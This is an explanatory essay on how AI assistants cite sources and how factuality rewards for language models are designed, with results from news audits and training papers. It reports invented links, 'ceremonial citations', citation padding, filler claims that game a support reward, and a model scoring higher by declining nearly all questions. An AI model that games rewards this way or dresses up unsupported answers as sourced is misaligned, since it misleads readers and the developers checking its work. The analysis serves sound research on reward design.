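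Each test in the table takes more work than the one above it. A program can often check existence in a second by following a link, but somebody has to read the page to check support. Checking completeness also requires judging which claims need a source, since obvious ones, such as that corn exchanges traded corn, do not. The page itself is little help in checking reliability, because the editor has to find out where the guidebook's author got the story. An answer can pass all four tests and still be wrong if it repeats a newspaper's misprint.

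### What journalists found when they checked

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, examined the sourcing of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions, and they rated 2,709 of the answers. Each question began with a request to use reporting from the journalist's own broadcaster where possible.

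| | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

The journalists found every kind of failure listed in the first table. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced convincing links to pages that didn't exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on polarising topics.

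Other links worked but didn't support the text. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF detailed figures for China's exports and cited two sources, but many of the figures were in neither. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look thoroughly researched without supporting its claims.

Incomplete sourcing was mainly a problem with Gemini, which linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources, such as crediting a statement to CBC News when none of its five links led there. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded to the request for particular sources only by naming them in its text. If so, the request itself produced some of the false attributions.

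AI assistants have cited unreliable sources. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech website that the Czech army's intelligence service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity took a claim about Tesla owners from a satirical column without saying the column was satire.

A poorly sourced answer can still be accurate. Only 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, so at least 11% had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem. A reader who followed the links in those answers might not have been able to confirm them.

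The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The answers are also about 18 months old. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant problem had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier study. Still, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* similarly found that all eight AI search engines it tested were bad at citing news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* was still quoting the broadcasters' 2025 figures in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

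More recent reports on reliability are mixed. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that in July chatbots were still citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. A month later, Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda outlet in one answer and reject its claims in another.

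The broadcasters asked for sources in every question, so their figures show how often citations fail, but not whether asking for them helped.

### Paying a model to cite well

A developer can reward a model for including citations, but if each citation earned a point, the model would learn to add as many as possible. Perplexity has padded its answers in this way, though not necessarily for this reason. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The unused articles included one on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak in 2012.

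In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to prevent padding. They trained a search agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model that can search Wikipedia several times before it answers. Its output is either a short answer with a reason and a list of the passages it relied on, or a statement that it doesn't have enough information.

One of their questions is what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people who lived in the area where the racing-team founder Erich Zakowski was born. The agent first found that Zakowski was born in East Prussia. It then found a passage about an older Baltic tribe, also called the Curonians, which had merged with its neighbours by the 16th century, and considered giving that as the answer. The citation would have been real, and the passage does say that the tribe merged with others, but it is about a different group from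 the one in the question. The agent searched again and found the expected answer, that the Soviet Union had expelled the Curonians who stayed in East Prussia after the Second World War.

For each question, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored them on three things. Correctness was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for most abstentions. For coverage, an LLM judge had a list of the facts needed to reach the answer, and the score was the share of them that the cited passages contained. For redundancy, the same judge gave 0 if every citation was useful and up to 1 if more than about half were repetitive or irrelevant. The training signal was

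2 × correctness + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

with each score first converted into standard deviations above or below the average for that question's 16 answers.

The redundancy penalty was necessary because an agent could otherwise get full coverage without identifying which passages mattered. Each search returns about five passages, so after three searches an agent could cite all 15 or so. If the necessary facts were anywhere among them, it would score as well on coverage as an agent that cited only the two passages containing those facts. Zhang and colleagues call this "citation hacking". With the penalty, the agent that cited only those two passages scores higher.

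The penalty mostly works as a tiebreaker, though, because coverage has three times its weight. Suppose half of the answers cite everything, while the other half cite selectively but miss one necessary fact. If they are equally correct, the answers that cite everything are one standard deviation above average on both coverage and redundancy. They score 3 − 1 = 2 and the selective ones score −2, so training would favour padding.

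Coverage can outweigh correctness in the same way. If half the answers are wrong but cite all the evidence, and the other half are right but cite only some of it, the wrong ones score 3 − 2 = 1 and the right ones score −1. This should be rare, since an agent that has found all the evidence will usually answer correctly. The researchers weighted coverage heavily because an agent that learns only that its answer was wrong can't tell whether it failed to find the evidence or misread it.

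The credit for abstaining depends on how hard the question is for the agent. Before this training, the researchers estimated p, the probability that the agent would answer the question correctly, and set the basic credit at

1 − p^γ

where γ, which they call the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, abstaining on a question that the agent gets right one time in five earns about 0.28, slightly more than the 0.2 it would average by answering. On a question it gets right half the time, abstaining earns only 0.13. The credit also falls during training if the agent abstains more than expected, and rises if it abstains less.

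The table shows average results on three sets of questions that each require several facts. The agent had already learned from 5,000 successful searches by a larger model.

| Credit for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

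The adjusted credit removed more than a third of the errors and reduced correct answers by about 2 points. The fixed credit removed a similar number of errors but reduced correct answers by about 6 points. These runs compare ways of rewarding abstention, and none of the paper's three performance measures concerns citations, so we can't tell from these results whether the citation rewards improved the agent's sources.

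The coverage score also needs a list of facts prepared in advance. To use it for the Aldersby fire, a question writer would already have to know what is on the newspaper page. The agent could search only Wikipedia, so training did not reward it for learning which kinds of source to trust.

### Making invented references impossible

A developer can also prevent the model from citing a source it hasn't found. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed, searches an academic index and selects one of the papers it returns. Because the model never writes out a reference itself, every paper it cites exists, barring mistakes in the index.

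The model earned 1 point if it chose the paper that the passage's author had cited, and 0 otherwise. Training on 350 passages raised its success rate on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. Searching for the first eight significant words of each passage and submitting the top result would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. A much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training.

Authors sometimes cite the wrong paper, so a citation that matches the author's choice may not support the statement. Several papers may also support the same statement, in which case a citation the author didn't choose can still be a good one. Choi and colleagues treat finding the intended source as a first step and leave checking whether it supports the statement to a separate stage.

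Like a test scored on accuracy alone, this reward encourages guessing. If a model trained this way searched an archive that didn't hold the *Aldersby Herald*, it might well cite a general history of corn exchanges, a real book that wouldn't give the date of the fire.

### Can a program tell whether a source supports a claim?

Developers who want to reward models for well-supported claims need a verifier, a program that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five verifiers on the same cited answers to scientific questions. The answers came from four open models, used alone or within systems designed to review research papers. The most lenient verifier marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked roughly 14–18%.

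The researchers also tried the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled.

| Verifier | Accepted supported claims | Accepted unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 3% |

The strict verifiers caught nearly all the bad citations but also rejected most of the good ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between 3% and 18% comes from strict verifiers rejecting sound citations. That is probably right, but the error rates in the table can't apply directly to the models' own citations. A verifier that rejected three-quarters of the models' good citations would have flagged at least three-quarters of all their citations, and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 18% at most. The models' citations must have been easier to judge than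 the labelled pairs. Since nobody labelled the models' citations by hand, their true error rate is unknown.

The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were unsupported. On 300 cited sentences, agreement between pairs of verifiers was 0.90–0.96 for supported citations but only 0.27–0.30 for unsupported ones. For example, if two verifiers each flag 10 of 100 citations and only three are the same, their agreement is 0.30 on the flagged citations and 0.92 on the rest. A developer who looked only at overall agreement would miss that the verifiers flagged mostly different citations.

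These differences would matter in training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a citation the grader accepts, nothing for one it rejects and 0.3 for abstaining. At the rates in the table, AttrScore-3B would give a worthless citation 0.46 points on average, so the model would score higher by attaching one than by abstaining. DeBERTa-NLI would give a sound citation only 0.25 on average, so the model would score higher by abstaining even when it had good evidence. GPT-4o would give sound citations 0.46 on average and worthless ones 0.08, so the model would score higher by citing good evidence when it had it and abstaining when it didn't.

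But three of the verifiers give each citation a score, so a developer can change their rates by moving the cutoff. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs to catch the same share of bad citations, the three performed about equally well. The researchers therefore suggest using human-labelled cases to choose the cutoff. For instance, a developer can take 99 citations known to be unsupported, sort them by score, lowest first, and put the cutoff at the 90th. A new unsupported citation of the same kind will then score at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time.

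The cutoff needs to be set with examples of the same kind as the citations it will check. The researchers first set it using questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passage, with other passages from the same paper as the unsupported examples. Most of these unsupported examples were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. The average was 0.50 on harder cases, where people had judged that a passage on the right topic didn't support the claim. On those cases, a cutoff meant to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37%. Resetting it with harder examples restored the 90%, but people then had to review more flagged citations.

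A model under training could produce those harder cases, because citing a source on the right topic is an easy way to make a claim look well supported. The page about cattle prices is unlikely to get past a verifier, but a report of a different fire at the corn exchange might.

Even a perfect verifier would test only whether a source supports a claim. Goo and colleagues applied their verifier to medical questions whose labels recorded a study's conclusion. As they had expected, its verdicts matched the labels barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02).

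### Do people reward support or just citations?

Many rewards come from people's preferences instead of a verifier. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 12,652 votes from a version of Chatbot Arena in which the models can search the web, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. If two answers were otherwise alike, the one with more citations would have about a 55% chance of winning if it led by one unit on the researchers' standardised scale. The same lead in length would give the longer answer a 58% chance.

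The researchers then used a language model to check whether the citations supported the text in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and almost the same, 0.27, for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the text had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

I expect some of that similarity comes from errors in the checking. Verifiers often disagree about which citations are bad, and if the language model mislabelled many, the two groups would look more alike than they are. Some "irrelevant" citations were also loosely related to the claim, so readers may have found them useful. The results are correlations, so a model that cites more may also write better answers in ways the researchers didn't measure.

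Voters don't seem to reward reliable sources either. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant preference for answers citing higher-quality news outlets, after controlling for answer length and number of citations.

*SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, reports that voters clearly prefer relevant citations that match the text, and favour sheer numbers much less than voters in Search Arena do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, allowing for differences in length and content. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, also by experts, mismatches between the references in the text and the list at the end lowered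 an answer's chance of winning by about 10 points.

The experts knew the subject and could open the sources, which probably made padding less appealing to them. But the two platforms also receive different questions, and nobody has tested whether Search Arena's visitors would vote like researchers if they had more time or expertise.

In the same paper, researchers gave the comparisons to four LLM judges that couldn't open the sources. None of them clearly penalised mismatched references as the experts did. The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing the rest of its text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although this change is the most likely to stop a reader from finding the source. Wrong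 years in the past also lowered the preference more than years in the future, even though a future publication year is obviously impossible.

### Unearned authority or cheaper checking?

If most people don't check citations, requiring them could make false claims more convincing. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it names. Naming the BBC can therefore make people trust a claim the BBC never reported. This can also hurt the newsroom. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

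A citation does make an answer much easier to check. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian. Because Perplexity named the article, ARD's journalists could open it and see that the description wasn't there. Without the link, they would have had to search the programme's archive, and even then they might have wondered whether they had missed it.

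Which effect is larger depends on how persuasive citations are and how many readers check them. Suppose 40 out of 100 readers would believe a false date for the Aldersby fire with no source. If an invented reference raises that to 50, but a quarter of those readers look for the page and find nothing, about 38 still believe the date, slightly fewer than with no source. If the reference raises it to 60, 45 still believe the date. When a quarter of readers check, a bad citation misleads more people than no citation only if it raises belief by more than a third.

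A quarter is probably too high, because people who say they click through don't follow every link, and the ones who do may already have had doubts. If only one reader in 20 checks, a rise in belief of just over 5% would leave more people misled. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of good citations, which let a reader confirm a true date in a few minutes.

In training, a grader can open every source the model cites, so the developer doesn't have to rely on readers being curious enough to check. Requiring citations then rewards the model for finding real evidence, if the grader can tell a page that supports the claim from one that is only on the same topic. If the grader only counts references, the model will probably learn to produce Yle's ceremonial citations.

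## What happens when the grader looks the claims up?

A grader that checks only the cited pages depends on the model to name them. A grader can instead search for evidence itself, whether or not the answer cites a source, and credit only the claims it finds support for. This is closer to an editor asking "How do you know?" than having an LLM judge score claims without looking them up, although the grader does the research an editor would expect from the reporter.

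### From an answer to a single score

Suppose a model writes, "The Corn Exchange in Aldersby burned down on 9 March 1871, after a clerk knocked over a lamp. It was a sad day for the town." A language model splits this into claims that make sense on their own: the Corn Exchange in Aldersby burned down, the fire was on 9 March 1871, and a clerk started the fire by knocking over a lamp. It leaves out the second sentence because nobody could verify it. A program then searches the web for each claim, and a language model reads the results and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Training requires a single score per answer, so a formula combines the labels.

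Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a checker of this kind called VeriScore. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, their reward is

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first term is roughly the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth a little less than the one before. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

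The table works out the first two terms for an answer with ten claims, using natural logarithms and an illustrative λ of 0.1.

| Answer | F | T | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Without the two unsupported claims | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Original plus ten true but trivial claims | 18 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1.15 |

Deleting the unsupported claims raises the score, as it should. But the model gains even more by keeping them and adding ten facts nobody asked about, such as that corn exchanges traded corn or that 1871 was in the nineteenth century. The relevance term can reverse this. If μ is 0.1 and the padding loses the answer its relevance bonus, the padded version scores 1.15 and the shorter one 1.21. The padded version would still beat the original, which scores 1.05 with the bonus.

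The first term does discourage guessing, because another claim raises it on average only if the checker's chance of accepting that claim is higher than the term's current value. If the checker accepts only true dates, a date guessed from five market days has a 20% chance of passing, so on average it would lower a term of 0.73 but raise one below 0.2. The detail bonus makes guessing a little safer. At λ = 0.1, a claim in the original answer needs about a 65% chance of passing, instead of 73%, to raise the score on average.

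### What the reward did in training

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
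|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained for support and relevance, with λ set to 0. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and nearly a quarter more supported ones, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers.

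The model in the third row had the best factual scores, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

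The tests also used VeriScore, in its original and much slower form, so the grader used for testing was closely related to the one used in training. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, and they cite an estimate that doing so costs $4 per answer.

### Credit for changing the subject

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this result and those of four other methods. They found that Chen and colleagues' reward rises with the number of what they call filler claims, which are supported but irrelevant to the question.

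Amatya and colleagues asked one of their retrained models for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The answer consisted of a disclaimer that it had no information about him, a note that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and the names of a few famous designers. The first term of the reward was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Another answer, to a question about Rangi Te Kanawa, described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. The researchers had left the relevance term out of this training run by mistake, but it would have withheld only 0.1 points from either answer.

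The reward favors answers that go on like this after admitting ignorance. A bare "I don't know" contains no claims, so its first term is 0 ÷ 1 = 0, the same as for an answer whose only claim fails the check. Accuracy tests have the same flaw, but under this reward the model can earn credit by talking about something else.

However, the reproduction doesn't show that training made filler more common. Filler appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and the share ranged from 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote long answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims removed about 1.1 supported claims per biography for the retrained model and 1.4 for the original Llama. The falling win rates that Chen and colleagues report are better evidence that a stronger reward for detail produces more padding.

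The retrained model also gained far less than the published one. Its share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general questions, while Chen and colleagues had reported gains of about 21 and 20 points. The number of supported claims it made fell. Amatya and colleagues' result can't refute the published one, because they trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted a small add-on instead of the whole model.

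They then trained the same Llama model with each of the five methods and compared the results on common tests. Only two methods did significantly better than the untrained model. One gained less than two points. The other, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims on biographies because it had cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

Another method, KnowRL, was reported to improve accuracy on SimpleQA. Amatya and colleagues confirmed this with the published model, whose score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the score leaves out questions the model declines to answer. The share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two out of 500.

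Training on long answers can also change how a model handles short questions. On SimpleQA, the original Llama declined 81% of questions and got 15% wrong, while the model retrained with Chen and colleagues' method declined 41% and got 53% wrong. This shift had already appeared after the preparatory stage, in which the model learned from examples of long answers with explicit reasoning, so the reward didn't cause it.

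### How often is the checker right?

Two researchers on Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed on a claim, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were. By this measure, VeriScore errs mainly by rejecting claims it should accept, so the shares of supported claims in the tables above are, if anything, too low.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable results in *EAVer*. They measured how many unsupported claims each checker wrongly accepted on a human-labelled benchmark.

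| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42% | 0 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |

The search counts are averages over two benchmarks. EAVer is an 8-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained to group related claims and search only when its confidence is low. Its low search count matters in training, where a grader has to check every answer produced by the model being trained.

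One set of figures measures errors among the claims a checker accepted, and the other among the claims it should have rejected. That difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because the audit's rates imply that VeriScore had accepted only about 6% of the unsupported claims in the sample, not 50%. But the audit's annotators could use only the evidence they were shown, and its figures exclude claims they disagreed on, many of them probably hard. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a checker could also fail by finding the wrong pages.

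The difference affects whether guessing raises a model's score. If the checker accepts every true date and 6% of false ones, a guess among five possible market days passes about 25% of the time. If it accepts half of the false ones, the guess passes 60% of the time. The original Llama's answers scored about 0.5 on the first term, so adding such guesses would have lowered its score with the first checker and raised it with the second.

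Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, caught more unsupported claims than SAFE or VeriScore did with a search engine. A strong model has learned many facts, and searching doesn't help much if a weaker model misreads the results. Memory would be less useful for checking claims about the Aldersby fire.

Even a grader that reads its sources perfectly can judge a claim only against what its search returned. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages supported. A claim's grade can therefore change from supported to unsupported because the grader searched different sources, even if the claim and the facts stay the same.

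### When the evidence runs out

A checker should be able to report that it found too little evidence to decide. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search, open pages and choose among four verdicts. They state that one of these, "not enough information", doesn't mean the claim is false.

OpenFC's verdicts were right 70.4% of the time on average across six benchmarks, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with its own search tools. OpenFC was weaker on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The next table shows how often each system gave the right verdict on that set.

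| Correct verdict | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 75% | 82% |
| Refuted | 89% | 90% |
| Conflicting evidence | 26% | 3% |
| Not enough information | 11% | 20% |
| All claims | 75% | 77% |

Both systems usually gave another verdict when the correct one was that the evidence was insufficient. These errors hardly affect their overall accuracy because such claims are rare in fact-checkers' archives, making up about 9% of the AVeriTeC claims available for training. OpenFC did even worse on climate claims, where it recognised 6% of these cases, but it recognised 54% in a set of recent general claims.

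Searching can make a model too ready to give a verdict. On health claims, GPT-5.4 recognised 60% of the cases with insufficient evidence when it answered from memory and 46% when it could search. Perhaps it treated pages on the right topic as answers even when they didn't settle the claim.

A record with missing information can mislead a grader in a similar way. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to spot answers that cited an out-of-date internet standard. The judges saw summaries of the old standard and its replacement, but the researchers had removed any direct statement that one replaced the other. In some runs the judges also saw an entry from an official-looking record of which standards were in force. For 24 of the answers, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, which then listed the old standard as current.

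| Judge | Caught from the summaries alone | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did better with no record than with the incomplete one. With a complete record they caught nearly everything, so they were following the record whether or not it was complete. Changing the entry to say, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded hardly helped. The judges treated the absence of an entry as evidence that nothing had changed.

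With the warning, three judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also raised false alarms about standards that were still in force. GPT-5.5 raised eight false alarms in 48 cases, up from none. Shah and colleagues think the warning mostly made the judges ignore the record rather than weigh it against the summaries. These were narrow tests on technical documents, but a web search also provides an incomplete record.

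### Supported but wrong

A checker also has to decide what to do when the evidence may be wrong. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to assess first whether a sentence agrees with the supplied documents, and then whether it is correct. The second step lets the model reject a sentence that repeats a misprint in the documents, or accept a true one that they don't cover.

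Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with the novel *1984*. A document gives its publication date as 1949, and an answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it, although by their account he wrote it in 1948. They blame excessive trust in the document. An editor would more likely say that the document doesn't support the answer, because it gives the year the novel was published, not the year he wrote it. Carefully checking the answer against the document would catch the error without any outside knowledge.

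The reward model detected errors better than the alternatives but was still weak. In answers to search-engine questions, where about 12% of sentences were wrong, its F1 score for finding the wrong ones was 0.34. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are actually wrong with the share of all errors the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

The correctness reward still helped in training, especially alongside a second reward for usefulness. On 100 questions from an open dataset, the number of answers without errors rose from 66 to 86. On 94 harder questions, it rose from 48 to 59 with both rewards, but only to 50 with the correctness reward alone. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and for the harder set it was given hints about known mistakes.

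In the second step, the reward model can't look anything up, so it judges correctness from what it learned in training. For a fact it never learned, such as the date of the Aldersby fire, it is in effect judging plausibility again.

### What if a true claim has no source?

The most serious objection to requiring support is that it lowers the score for true claims when the grader can't find a source. If the only record of the Aldersby fire is in a county archive, a model that gives the right date loses as much as it would for a false one. Common knowledge can fail too, because few people write down that a corn exchange needs a roof. A new finding has no supporting pages at first. True claims lose the most on subjects that the web covers badly, and the rule could teach a model to avoid those subjects.

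A newsroom would accept losing some true claims. An editor who can't confirm a date leaves it out, knowing it may be true, so readers get a little less information but can trust the rest. That tradeoff is less attractive when a third of the checker's rejections are wrong, as was the case with VeriScore in the audit.

One reply is to exempt common knowledge. How exempt claims are scored matters, because the facts about garden design were common knowledge too. If an exempt claim counts as supported, the exemption rewards filler. If it counts towards neither F nor T, the model can include it where it helps the reader without raising or lowering its score. The answer with ten trivial claims would then go back to 0.95.

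Somebody still has to decide which claims are exempt from checking. An LLM judge might let an invented date through because fires on market days sound familiar. Filters also remove too many claims. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the language model that sorted claims by relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

A second reply is to score unsupported claims separately from false ones. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, do this by comparing each sentence of a model's reasoning with evidence supplied for the question. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, go further and penalise only contradictions.

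| The evidence | Support required | Three-way score (Li and Ng) | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Credit | +1 | Passes |
| Says nothing either way | No credit | 0 | Passes |
| Contradicts the claim | No credit | −1 | Whole answer scores 0 |

Li and Ng average the scores over all the sentences. Nine supported sentences average 1. Adding a neutral sentence lowers that to 0.9, and adding a contradicted one instead lowers it to 0.8. The penalty for an unsupported claim is therefore half that for a false one, which seems a reasonable compromise. But this scheme relies on the checker to recognise missing evidence, which OpenFC and GPT-5.4 usually failed to do on AVeriTeC.

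If the grader penalises only contradictions, true claims without a source pass, but so do false claims that no source contradicts. "9 March" and "22 October" would both pass. The grader again has to show that a claim is false. "I don't know" also passes because it contradicts nothing, so a model could get full marks by never answering. Chen, Asai and colleagues guarded against this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour and by stopping training early if its other skills declined.

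The researchers nevertheless report that the method led to 39.3% fewer hallucinations in long answers, with nearly as many correct claims as before. Their tests counted a claim as wrong if the evidence didn't support it, so the model had become more careful about unsupported claims even though training didn't directly penalise them. One reason may be that they dropped training questions for which they found fewer than three documents. The model therefore trained on questions where the documents were likely to contradict its errors, and some of the caution it learned seems to have carried over to unsupported claims. A developer who trained it on questions like the Aldersby one would have less reason to expect that caution.

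The penalty could also vary with the stakes. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that gives 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed amount, ε, for every claim, so a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is greater than ε. The paper uses the same ε throughout, but a developer could set it at 0.5 for the date of a fire and 0.95 for the dose of a drug. That would let a model offer a likely but unconfirmed date while discouraging it from offering an equally uncertain dose.

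This doesn't solve the filler problem. A trivial claim that is certain to be correct scores 1 − ε, which is positive unless ε is so high that no claim can score above zero. At ε = 0.5, ten such claims score 5 points, so the developer still needs a relevance test or a length limit.

### Which newsroom rules carry over?

Some newsroom rules carry over to AI training almost unchanged. PolitiFact bases its rulings on the information available when the speaker made the claim, and OpenFC's search tools hide pages published after the claim's date. PolitiFact's checkers can use earlier fact-checks to find sources but have to confirm the facts themselves. Wang and colleagues enforce a stricter version of this rule by blocking fact-checking sites, so the model has to find evidence instead of copying a verdict.

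The rule about independent sources would be useful but is harder to automate. A checker that finds the Aldersby date on five websites may count it as well supported, even if all five copied the same guidebook. None of the rewards above tests whether sources are independent. A developer could at least have the checker trace each page to its source and count pages with the same source only once, though many pages don't say where they got a fact.

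A bigger difference is which claims get checked. PolitiFact picks important claims that a typical person would wonder about. VeriScore takes every verifiable claim it can extract and weights them equally, so a correct remark about the soil can offset a wrong date. It has also counted bare song titles as claims, and "was a community leader" twice in one answer. An editor asked to pick the three most important claims in each answer would ignore nearly all the filler, and a grader could do the same before searching.

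Fact-checkers also publish their reasons, and readers who know better can write in to object. Chen and colleagues' training involved about 640,000 verdicts, from roughly 16,000 answers with about 40 claims each, and nobody outside the project could object to any of them. At $4 an answer, having people check every answer would have cost about $64,000. A large company could afford that, but waiting days for each score would be too slow for training. Checking a random sample is more practical, provided the developer looks at rejected claims as well as accepted ones.

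When PolitiFact gets a ruling wrong, it can correct the article. A developer who finds a mistake in the checker can fix it for future answers, but the model has already learned from the old scores and may need retraining. The mistake may also have become more frequent during training. If the checker reliably accepts a page about another fire in Aldersby as evidence for the date of this one, the model can learn to give the other fire's date. A politician might also learn to phrase claims in ways that fact-checkers rate leniently, but more slowly, because a politician gets only a handful of rulings while a model in training gets thousands of scores.
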